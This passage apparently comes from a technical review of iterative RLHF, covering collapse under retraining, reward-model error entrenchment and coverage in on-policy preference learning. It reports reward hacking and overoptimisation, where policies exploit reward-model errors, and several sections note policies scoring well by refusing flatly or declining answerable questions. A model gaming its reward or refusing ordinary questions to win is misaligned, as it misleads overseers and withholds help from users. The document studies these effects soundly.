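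Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

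Mixing in reference data at each step, with two parts reference data to one part picks, kept the class proportions roughly even while the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference, but with four candidates per choice, the proof requires the picks to make up less than a quarter of the training data. More simply, if half of the training data comes from the reference in every round, the mixture itself keeps every response at or above half of its reference probability.

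In the retraining loop, the model has to reproduce the reference data. The fixed source of responses in Chen, He and colleagues' work imposes no such requirement, because it only affects which responses the raters compare. A developer who adds old or outside responses to the comparisons gets more evidence about them, but the policy can still stop producing them.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on the responses users pick, any possible response can then take over, provided that it starts with a large enough share and users already lean towards it. That response need not be the one users would have preferred at the outset. If enough of the training data is reference data, the model and its users reach the same end state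 wherever they start.

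## The case that retraining entrenches the reward model's errors

The theorems of Chen, He and colleagues do not cover errors in the reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue that ordinary training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those responses can reinforce the model's errors instead of removing them. They call the result *alignment collapse*.

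### What ordinary policy training leaves out

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. The policy's objective, $J(\theta,\phi)$, is the average score of its responses minus the KL penalty. When the developers retrain the reward model on the policy's responses, they arrive at the parameters that best fit the labels on those responses, $\phi^*(\theta)$. The objective after retraining is therefore $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, in which $\theta$ appears twice. By the chain rule, its slope has two parts:

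$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{current reward}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

The current-reward part is the gain from shifting probability towards responses that score well now. The steering part is the effect of the policy's responses on the reward model's future parameters, and so on future scores. Standard algorithms hold the reward model fixed while they update the policy, which amounts to setting $d\phi^*/d\theta$ to zero and removes the steering part. *PARL* (2023) had already pointed out that alignment algorithms neglected how their objective depends on data the policy generates, and Gauthier and colleagues work out what the steering part contains.

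They use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. An influence function gives the change in a model's fitted parameters when one training example counts for slightly more. For a response $y$ it is

$$\mathcal I(y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(y),$$

where $\nabla_\phi\ell(y)$ is the slope of the loss on that response, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place. An example moves the parameters a long way if the model fits it badly and the other data constrain the relevant parameters only loosely. A policy that gives a response more often also gives it more weight in the next training set, so the influence function describes what that does to the reward model.

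Let $\bar g$ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the average score of the policy's responses fastest. Training on the full slope of $F$ is then the same as ordinary training on an *effective reward*,

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(y)\rangle,$$

which adds to the current score the effect that giving $y$ more often has on the average score after retraining.

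Honest labels limit how far a policy can inflate its own future scores when it is rewarded for its effect on them. The paper first assumes that raters rate each response at its true quality $U(y)$ and that the reward model fits these ratings by least squares. If the reward model has a freely adjustable constant, the best fit makes the average score of the policy's responses equal to their average true quality. $F$ is then average true quality minus the KL penalty, which is what the developers want to maximise. The equality need not hold when raters only compare pairs, as they do in most RLHF, although the paper derives a similar effective reward for that case.

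### The sign of the correction

With least squares, the slope of the loss on a response is its error, $r(y)-U(y)$, times the slope of its score. In the simplest version of the correction, which looks only at a response's effect on its own score, the steering term becomes

$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2.$$

The correction always has the opposite sign to the error. Suppose an overrated response has a score of 3 and a true quality of 1, and an underrated one has a score of 1 and a true quality of 3. If the policy gives the overrated response more often, raters mark it down and retraining lowers its score, so the correction is negative. If the policy gives the underrated response more often, retraining raises its score, so the correction is positive. With corrections a quarter the size of the errors, the effective rewards are 2.5 and 1.5. At half the size, both are 2,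 and at full size, they equal the true qualities.

When the reward model underrates a rare response, such as C after its unlucky first round, the correction is a bonus for producing that response, which ordinary training does not include. With the bonus, raters would see more of C, and the gap would start to close.

The sign of the correction is less certain in the full formula, which uses the average direction $\bar g$ instead of the response's own direction. Retraining that lowers one response's score may raise the scores of others that the policy gives more often. An overrated response can then receive a positive correction.

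### Would honest labels not correct the error?

The obvious objection is that exploiting an error leads to its correction, because raters see more of the overrated responses and can mark them down.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize the objection in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a step that raises the policy's reward also raises the reward model's loss on the new responses, which makes those responses useful for retraining. One condition is that such steps move the policy to where the reward model's errors are larger, so the proof assumes much of its conclusion. In their experiments, a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when the policy kept learning, but only to 76.5% when they froze the policy. However, no rater labelled the responses. The reward model sorted them by its own scores, so a response it badly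 overrated counted as a good example.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a better test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with much smaller reward models, and used a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. After one round they saw severe *overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. The gold score turned negative at a KL divergence beyond about 200. When they used fresh labels in each round and restarted the policy from its original state, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores over four rounds, and the collapse at high divergence disappeared. This happened even when they discarded the old comparisons, though keeping them worked better. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

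Retraining can also remove errors that researchers look for. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the researchers searched for responses that a reward model overrated, added about 1,000 pairs to the original data with these responses labeled as rejected, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded.

Fresh labels often help, so any case for entrenchment has to explain when they do not. Gauthier and colleagues give two explanations that are easy to confuse. Their main argument is that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. In an appendix, they allow that retraining may correct such an error, but say that by then the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model misjudges.

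Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in a clinical setting in which researchers trained a new reward model on data aimed at the behaviours a policy had exploited. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. When they trained a policy on it, quality on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. Most of the exploited behaviours were different from the earlier ones. This is still a serious problem for developers, but it differs from a gap that grows in one place.

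### When a correct label leaves the ranking wrong

Retraining leaves the policy stuck only if the reward model cannot fit old and new responses together. Suppose, for example, that short, medium and long answers have lengths 1, 2 and 4 and true qualities 1, 2 and 1, and that the reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length by a single weight $w$.

The reward model is trained on short and medium answers. It fits both perfectly with $w=1$ but gives long answers a score of 4. The policy moves to long answers, and raters give them a 1. If the next reward model trains on those ratings alone, it sets $w=0.25$ and scores long answers correctly. But it scores medium answers 0.5 and short ones 0.25, both too low, so long answers still rank first and the policy keeps producing them.

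Keeping all three kinds of rating does not help this reward model, because the best single weight is then 0.43, which still ranks long answers first. A reward model that could also fit a curve would match all three qualities if the old ratings were still in the data. It could not locate the peak from ratings of long answers alone.

The example depends on raters giving absolute scores. If raters instead compared the long answers with short ones from a fixed reference policy, they would find both equally good. The fitted weight would be zero, so the reward model would stop favouring length, though it would still miss that medium answers are best. The paper's own version for pairs compares one response from the policy with one from the reference, so it already has this safeguard, which pairs drawn entirely from the current policy lack.

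The theory depends on this kind of misspecification, in which no setting of the reward model's parameters can match the true preferences. If the reward model could match them all, the slope of the loss would be zero on every response, and the steering term would also be zero, apart from the effects of regularisation. The theory also assumes that the developers retrain to the exact best fit on everything the policy might produce, so it does not cover the reward model's error about C, which came from a few noisy comparisons.

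Gauthier and colleagues also prove that the policy can settle permanently on a poor response. In their example, each response is a list of numbers, and the reward model scores it by a weighted sum. In each round, the policy gives the single response with the highest score after a penalty for size, and the reward model updates its weights on that response alone. The numbers in every response therefore have the same proportions as the starting weights, so raters never see evidence of which numbers matter.

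An accompanying simulation represents each response as 50 numbers, three of which affect its quality, and sets the maximum quality at 10. With the simulation's settings and typical starting weights, the formula puts the final response at a true quality of about 3.9. The reward model scores that response almost exactly right, but it scores the best possible response, which the policy never produces, at about 2.8 instead of 10. Honest labels do not close this coverage gap. The gap is artificial, though, because raters would see other proportions if the policy varied its responses even slightly.

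### Capacity and memory in the ten-dimensional simulation

The main simulation uses a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. Each response is a list of ten numbers, and its true quality is 10 at a single target and falls with distance from it. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and produces five new responses, each labelled with its true quality. The reward model trains only on the latest 50 responses, which come from the last ten rounds. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away.

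The researchers then varied the reward model's size and its memory, with five random seeds for each setting. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units, which raises the parameter count from about 1,400 to about 69,000, largely eliminated the collapse. With the small network, increasing the memory from one response to 50 or 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping every response since the start brought the policy close to the target.

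Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is especially likely when the reward model has too little capacity to represent true quality. But in their own memory experiment, the small network with a full history guided the policy nearly to the target, so it evidently had enough capacity for that. With a short memory, it probably overwrote what it had learned about older responses as it fitted new ones, and the larger network may have forgotten less. If so, keeping the old data is a simpler remedy than enlarging the network. These network sizes are a poor guide to real reward models, which are far larger but also score far more varied responses.

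### Foresighted policy optimisation

To remedy this, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds the missing steering term to the policy's objective, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$. They describe three versions.

The *exact* version uses the full formula, which requires the true quality of each response and the inverse of $H$. The matrix $H$ has as many rows and columns as the reward model has parameters, so nobody can compute its inverse for a large network.

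The formula also assumes strong convexity, meaning the reward model's loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally violate this. The researchers checked 81 points along a training run of their small network, and at every one the loss curved downwards in some direction. The exact and simplified corrections still pushed the policy in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports using the simplification to approximate the exact formula, but the exact formula does not describe what retraining would do where the loss is not bowl-shaped.

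The *relaxed* version drops the inverse and replaces the average direction $\bar g$ with the response's own, which gives the simple correction above. It is cheap, but it still uses the true quality. Written out, the relaxed objective before the penalty is

$$(1-\gamma k)\,r(y)+\gamma k\,U(y),\qquad k=\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2,$$

a mixture of the reward model's score and the true quality. In the 50-number simulation, $\gamma k$ is 1.2 at the best response, so the objective there gives true quality more than its full weight. In the ten-number simulation the relaxed version also reached the target where standard training failed, but it too had the true quality to guide it. That makes its success weak evidence for foresight as such.

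The *lookahead* version replaces the unknown error with an estimate. If one training step has just lowered a response's score, the score was probably too high, and if the step raised it, the score was probably too low. For numerical ratings the correction is simply the latest score minus the score from the previous reward model,

$$r_{\phi_t}(y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(y).$$

For pairs, the same idea applies to the difference between the two responses' scores. Raters still label the reward model's training data, but the policy update needs no further labels.

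This reasoning strictly holds only for a response that the reward model has just trained on. For other responses, it depends on training having moved the scores of similar responses in the right direction. The score of a response unlike anything in the latest comparisons will hardly change. The lookahead version can therefore help raise an underrated response that raters still occasionally see, but it does little for one that has dropped out of the data.

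### The test on a language model

In the language-model test, the policy started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller language model, with only its final linear layer trained. Training only that layer gives the reward model very limited capacity, and the simulations suggest collapse is most likely under that condition. It also makes the loss convex, so the theory fits this test better than it would fit a fully trained network.

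Training ran for 500 iterations with one prompt each. The policy generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens, and the researchers chose the one with the highest score, with or without an FPO correction. They trained the policy to imitate the chosen answer and trained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer.

The researchers used a frozen copy of the same Llama model as the rater. It scored each answer by how predictable the text was under the model, averaged over tokens, and the researchers converted score differences into preference probabilities. The "true" preferences therefore favoured text that the original policy was already likely to write. The relaxed version uses these preferences directly to choose answers, so it may work partly as an extra penalty on moving away from the starting policy.

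After training, each policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger language model, judged the answers in pairs without being told which policy had produced each one.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
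| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's advantage is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. The lookahead version, the only one that developers could use without extra labels, has a much weaker result. Nearly half its comparisons were ties, and its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each of the three policies came from a single training run with one random seed, so differences between runs could also explain a margin of this size.

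The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's actual error for about 93% of the candidate answers from the training run. Wrong signs are therefore unlikely to explain why the estimate had only a small effect on the final answers.

Part of the relaxed version's lead may come from caution. It declined to answer four of the paper's ten example questions, including one on whether common vaccines permanently alter a person's DNA, which the policy from standard training answered correctly. The judge was told to punish confident false statements, so a policy that declined more often could win comparisons without answering more questions correctly. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general ability did not noticeably suffer.

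The comparisons also leave out the original Llama model, so it is unclear whether standard training made the policy's answers worse, as alignment collapse predicts, or improved them less than FPO did. The researchers did not track how often the policy gave the kinds of answer that the reward model underrated, or whether the reward model's errors on those answers grew. To show a widening coverage gap, they would have needed to measure the reward model's error after every round on a fixed, labeled set of such answers from outside the current policy.

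## The case that sampling from the policy closes the gaps

Developers adopted repeated rounds of data collection partly to close a coverage gap. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models predicted people's choices well on average but became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a lack of data, because their early models had written few responses that good.

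To remedy the gaps in their preference data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from the newest policies, mixed those comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy about once a week. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models but on only 67% of pairs from the later policies. Bai and colleagues took the difference to mean that good responses are harder to tell apart.

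A controlled test gives better evidence for the remedy. The researchers trained two reward models, each on about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness, and then trained a policy against each one. The first dataset came mostly from the earliest models. The second drew equally on the first dataset, on models that kept the best-scoring of several responses, and on the later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the second dataset. The amount of data cannot explain this, because the two datasets were the same size.

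The new comparisons covered the kinds of responses the policy was already moving toward, and at least one other gap remained. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they marked the more harmful of the two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. The policies did not learn to explain why a request was harmful or to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues also worried that training would make the policies' responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

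### Coverage as a spread of features

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why fresh samples should help even when they aren't designed to explore. It analyses a form of online DPO in which each new policy is trained only on the latest round's labels and the reference policy never changes.

In this model, every response has $d$ numerical features, and every policy has $d$ weights. A policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e$ raised to the weighted sum of its features. The *target* is the best policy under the penalised objective with the true scores. The distance between a policy's weights and the target's weights measures how much the policy still has to learn.

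Coverage depends on how widely the features vary among the sampled responses. Let $V_\pi(u)$ be the variance of the features along a direction $u$, among the responses that $\pi$ gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by the policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi)=\max_u \frac{V_{\pi^*}(u)}{V_\pi(u)},$$

and, as before, a small value is good. If the target's responses vary a lot in some direction and the policy's responses hardly vary in it, the policy's comparisons contain little evidence about that direction.

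For the rare response C from the first section, one feature is enough, equal to 1 for C and 0 for any other response. If C has share $p$, the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is half the chance that a random pair compares C with a different response. Coverage is therefore the number of these useful pairs the target would produce, divided by the number the current policy produces. The target gives C 5.3% of the time, which makes about 10 useful pairs in 100. The first policy produces 3.9, so its coverage is 2.5. Coverage worsens to 7.4 if C wins one of its first four comparisons and improves to 0.9 if C wins three.

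This measure never exceeds the largest ratio of probabilities and can be far smaller, because different responses can share features. It depends on the features capturing whatever matters to raters.

### How one round improves the next

Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the policy's distance from the target after $k$ rounds, and let $C_*(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. Kim and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the next limit is given by

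$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C_*(r_k),$$

where $\xi$ is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons in the round, apart from a logarithmic factor. Better coverage in one round means a smaller error after it. A smaller error means that the new policy is closer to the target, where the worst possible coverage is better. They call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

The worst coverage at distance $r$ is at most $e^{2r}$, and it is 1 at distance zero because the target covers itself. Suppose the worst coverage equals this bound, the policy starts at distance 3, and each round has enough comparisons to make $\xi=0.01$.

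| After round | Limit on the distance | Worst coverage at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement in coverage happens in the first two rounds. After that, batch size determines the remaining error. By the same formula, a learner that sampled only from the first policy would need about 315 batches to get as close as the on-policy learner gets with five.

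With a quarter as many comparisons per round, $\xi$ is 0.04 and the limit after the first update is 4.02. This is worse than the starting distance, so the guarantee doesn't show any improvement. The batch-size threshold below which this happens is roughly proportional to the first policy's coverage of the target. Training may still go well below the threshold, but the proof no longer rules out a bad first update that makes the next batch less informative.

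Like many worst-case proofs, this one has constants far too large to help a developer decide how many comparisons to buy. With ten features and a penalty strength of 0.1, reaching $\xi=0.01$ would take more than 170 million comparisons per round, before including the logarithmic factor. The proof is useful because it shows that a threshold exists and that it rises as coverage worsens.

### How many comparisons each approach needs

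Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable distance from the target, $R$ a limit on the starting distance and $C$ the worst coverage at distance $R$. Leaving out constants and lesser logarithmic factors, the totals are

$$\text{first policy only: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

For $C=400$, $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, learning from the first policy takes 40,000 comparisons. On-policy learning needs only the larger of its two terms, 900 and 1,360, so it takes 1,360 comparisons, about 29 times fewer.

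Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, and in their opening summary they give only the second on-policy term, of order $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. But the first term is larger when the acceptable error is small. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, on-policy learning needs 90,000 comparisons and learning from the first policy needs 4 million, about 44 times as many. This ratio stays at $C/R^2$ however small the error becomes. On-policy sampling removes the need for extra comparisons to make up for poor initial coverage, but reaching a smaller error still takes more comparisons.

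The figure for the first policy is also a worst case. Kim and colleagues construct a family of problems on which no method can do better using only that policy's comparisons, but other problems may be easier. On-policy learning must still draw its first batch from the same policy, and that batch must be roughly as large as $C$, so learning about a response that the policy almost never gives still takes many comparisons.

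The analysis also suggests how to divide comparisons between rounds. The batch needed to reduce the distance by a fixed proportion grows with $C_*(r)/r^2$. With $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$, this ratio is 45 at distance 3, 7 at distance 1 and 122 at distance 0.1. Developers would therefore want large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when they need precision.

### Choosing responses for what they would teach

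Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that a learner must explore on purpose. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies in each round. The main policy is the best guess from all the comparisons so far, with the original policy as a fixed reference. The second, called the enhancer, favors responses whose difference from the main policy's responses is most uncertain, within a limit on how far it may move from the main policy.

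This exploration removes the need for any assumption about the coverage of the initial data. Each batch must have about $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ is now the acceptable shortfall in the penalised objective, and the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features. Ten features would require about 36 rounds. If the initial data already covers the target well, the second response can come from the reference policy instead.

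Nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty that the enhancer should maximise when the model is a neural network. In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues instead used a simpler method, generating eight responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. This favours responses that already score well, so it would not help one that the reward model underrates.

Kim and colleagues' method needs only two rounds. It draws half its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. The fixed half follows a *G-optimal design*, a rule from experimental statistics that picks the mix of observations with the smallest worst-case uncertainty. They first compute a design over the responses to each prompt, then use these designs to decide how often to sample each prompt.

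If the only feature is whether a response is C, the optimal design samples C half the time. More than a quarter of all pairs would then compare C with another response, up from about 4% under the first policy. After the first round, the half of the pairs drawn from this fixed design has ruled out large errors in every direction, so the new policy covers the target well. In the second round, comparisons sampled from that policy make the estimate precise. The number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the first policy's coverage.

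To compute the design, the developers would need the features of every possible response to every prompt, and a way to produce the responses it selects. With an open-ended language model, they would have neither. Kim and colleagues did not include the hybrid sampler in their experiments.

A fixed reference policy provides some exploration. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, 2025) compare one response from the current best-guess policy with one from the reference policy, and keep all past comparisons. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\ln T$, without any bonus for uncertain responses. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

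C's share could not fall below 0.7% at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, it could fall to about one in a million, but the reference policy would still supply C in 2% of pairs. The bound on the shortfall also contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so it guarantees much less when the penalty is weak.

### Tests on language models

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and the labels came from a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the on-policy learner generated two new summaries per prompt, which the reward model labelled. The offline learner trained for five passes over the labels from the first round. On average over five runs, the on-policy learner improved strongly, while the offline learner levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

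They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger open model from Meta, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, again using a reward model to label the data. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Before this training, the model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
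|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

Preference distillation trains on the reward model's predicted probability that one response wins, rather than on a single win or loss. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' scores and uses the previous policy as the reference in every round. Kim and colleagues predicted that updating the reference this way would eventually harm the policy, because each round applies the same reward again. Their calibrated version first subtracts from the reward part of what the policy has already learned.

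REBEL did get worse after the third round, as predicted, but by less than a point on an 805-prompt benchmark, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The gains from the first round to the third are larger and appear with all four methods.

The on-policy learner in the summarisation test saw five times as many different labelled pairs as the offline learner. The theorem compares learners with equal numbers of comparisons, so the test does not separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data. The researchers also measured neither coverage nor the accuracy of the learned preferences on rare responses.

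Xiong and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using a three-billion-parameter model, with a gold reward model in place of raters. Offline DPO trained on about 77,000 comparisons. The iterative learner started with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, with the reference policy supplying the second response in each new pair. The iterative learner's average gold score was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the scores were 2.46 and 1.71.

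A third method reached 2.59 and 2.41 without new labels from the gold model. It fitted a reward model to the fixed comparisons and used it to label responses sampled in several steps from improving policies. Most of the iterative learner's advantage therefore seems achievable without new gold labels. The iterative learner's gold labels may have corrected some of the reward model's errors, but these scores are weak evidence that they closed any gaps. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues, which used new labels in every round, give more direct evidence that reward models can improve.

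### What the guarantee needs

Kim and colleagues' proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, the DPO solution can depend on which pairs the developers sample. Each round may then have a different target, and the argument about shrinking distance no longer applies. Wu and colleagues avoid the assumption by targeting the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for raters' preferences under the same penalty. That equilibrium does not depend on the sampling, so the learner can still converge on it.

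The policy class must also contain the target. If no setting of the weights matches the target, Kim and colleagues say the result still holds with an added error term. More comparisons do not remove that term. It may also be large for rare responses, because the fit favours the kinds of response that dominate the data. The reward model in the previous section that scored answers only by length had this problem.

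Labels may be noisy, but on average they must reflect the true preferences. If they come from a biased judge, the policy converges on that judge's preferences. In the experiments above, the judge was a fixed reward model, so any gap in its training data would remain. For methods that learn directly from reward scores, Kim and colleagues include the reward model's error as a floor that more rounds cannot lower. The theory also assumes a single source of labels, so it doesn't cover raters who disagree systematically.

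The batch must also exceed the threshold. In the example with C, about four useful pairs were too few to make the first update reliable. A batch of 10,000 pairs would contain about 390 useful ones, and the chance that C loses most of them would be negligible. Extra comparisons therefore solve the problem for one known kind of response, but a policy has many other rare kinds, and even a large dataset may contain only a few useful pairs for most of them.

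The guarantee is also weaker for responses that are rare under the target. The required batch size is inversely proportional to the smallest variance of the target's features in any direction. If the target gave C 0.1% of the time instead of 5.3%, this variance would be about 50 times smaller, and the batch would need to be about 50 times larger for the same coverage. An unusual answer that only a few people want could easily be this rare.

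### Why the collapse theorems can also be true

Chen, He and colleagues assume that developers know every preference exactly, so small batches introduce no error. They study where repeated updates lead, whereas Kim and colleagues study how many noisy comparisons a learner needs to reach a fixed target. The results agree where their assumptions overlap. With Bradley–Terry preferences that are known exactly and a fixed reference, the choice of sampling makes no difference to DPO, and the policy reaches the target in one update and stays there.

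Kim and colleagues criticise REBEL because its repeated rounds in effect keep weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, until the policy gives only the highest-scoring response. This matches the collapse that Chen, He and colleagues prove occurs when the reference follows the policy completely. On-policy sampling works with either a fixed or a moving reference, so a developer can get the benefits of fresh comparisons and avoid this kind of collapse by keeping the reference fixed.

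Gauthier and colleagues' entrenchment argument concerns a reward model that cannot represent the true preferences. Kim and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the policy class contains the target. Neither result shows which assumption better describes a large reward model trained on real comparisons.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a policy can cover the target well and still lose variety, because the target itself may be narrow. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a response that is 1 point better than the rest and starts with a 2% share has a target share of 99.8%. A policy that reaches this target has learned the preference correctly, but only about 4 in every 1,000 new pairs would compare that response with anything else. If raters' preferences later changed, or the first labels had been wrong, the policy would produce very few comparisons that could reveal the change or the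 error.

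## Whether the policy ever produces the missing responses

The theorems that favour on-policy sampling require batches large enough to include responses the initial policy rarely produces. Whether they apply therefore depends largely on how often the policy produces those responses.

Suppose the policy gives a certain kind of response to a prompt with probability $p$, and the developers draw $k$ responses independently. The chance that at least one of them is of that kind is

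$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Probability $p$ | Chance of appearing in a pair ($k=2$) | Chance of appearing in a set of four ($k=4$) | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 34% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.04% | about 30,000 |

If the policy gives a rare response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is close to $kp$, so going from two samples to four only doubles it. Sampling across many prompts helps if the same kind of response suits all of them. In 10,000 pairs, a kind with $p=0.0001$ appears twice on average, and 14% of the time it doesn't appear at all. Using many prompts doesn't help with an answer that suits only one of them, because that prompt may come up only once.

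### How many draws a learner needs

More rounds of ordinary training do not solve this problem. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) constructed a case with one prompt and two responses, in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. They proved that for any penalty strength $\beta$ below about 0.087, online DPO that keeps all past comparisons has a fixed chance of running for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds without producing a policy that comes close to the best one. The same holds for offline DPO and for DPO with large batches.

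That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. These are realistic penalties. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that 0.01 and 0.02 were about the best values for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a broader bound, which applies to any learner that gets its responses by sampling from policies in a given family. In the worst case, one hidden response is much better than the rest, and the reference policy hardly ever produces it. To find it, the learner must either try parameter settings blindly, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of parameters, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the response appears.

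The second option takes about $C$ draws, where $C$ is the best policy's coverage ratio when sampling from the reference policy. If the best policy nearly always gives the hidden response, $C$ is about $1/p$, or 100 draws at $p=0.01$ and 10,000 at $p=0.0001$. A strong KL penalty lowers $C$, but only because the best policy under that penalty also seldom gives the response.

Kim and colleagues summarise both results too broadly when they say that any learner, online or offline, needs roughly $C$ samples. Xie and colleagues' result is about DPO, and Foster and colleagues count generated responses, not comparisons. The difference between responses and comparisons matters because generating thousands of responses can cost less than having people compare them.

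Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling method uses this difference. It draws many pairs from the reference policy and collects feedback only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. The learner can search tens of thousands of responses for a rare one while the amount of feedback stays bounded.

The method needs numerical features that capture what matters to raters, but only for the responses it draws, whereas the optimal-design sampler in the previous section needs them for every possible response. The final policy also takes a lot of compute to use, because each answer requires up to about $C$ draws from the reference policy.

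None of these bounds applies to off-policy sampling from a source that often gives the missing response.

### What 21 language models leave out

To measure how much is missing in practice, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the answers people prefer with the answers language models give. In their example, someone tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never gives the religious reply, preference comparisons cannot record that anyone prefers it.

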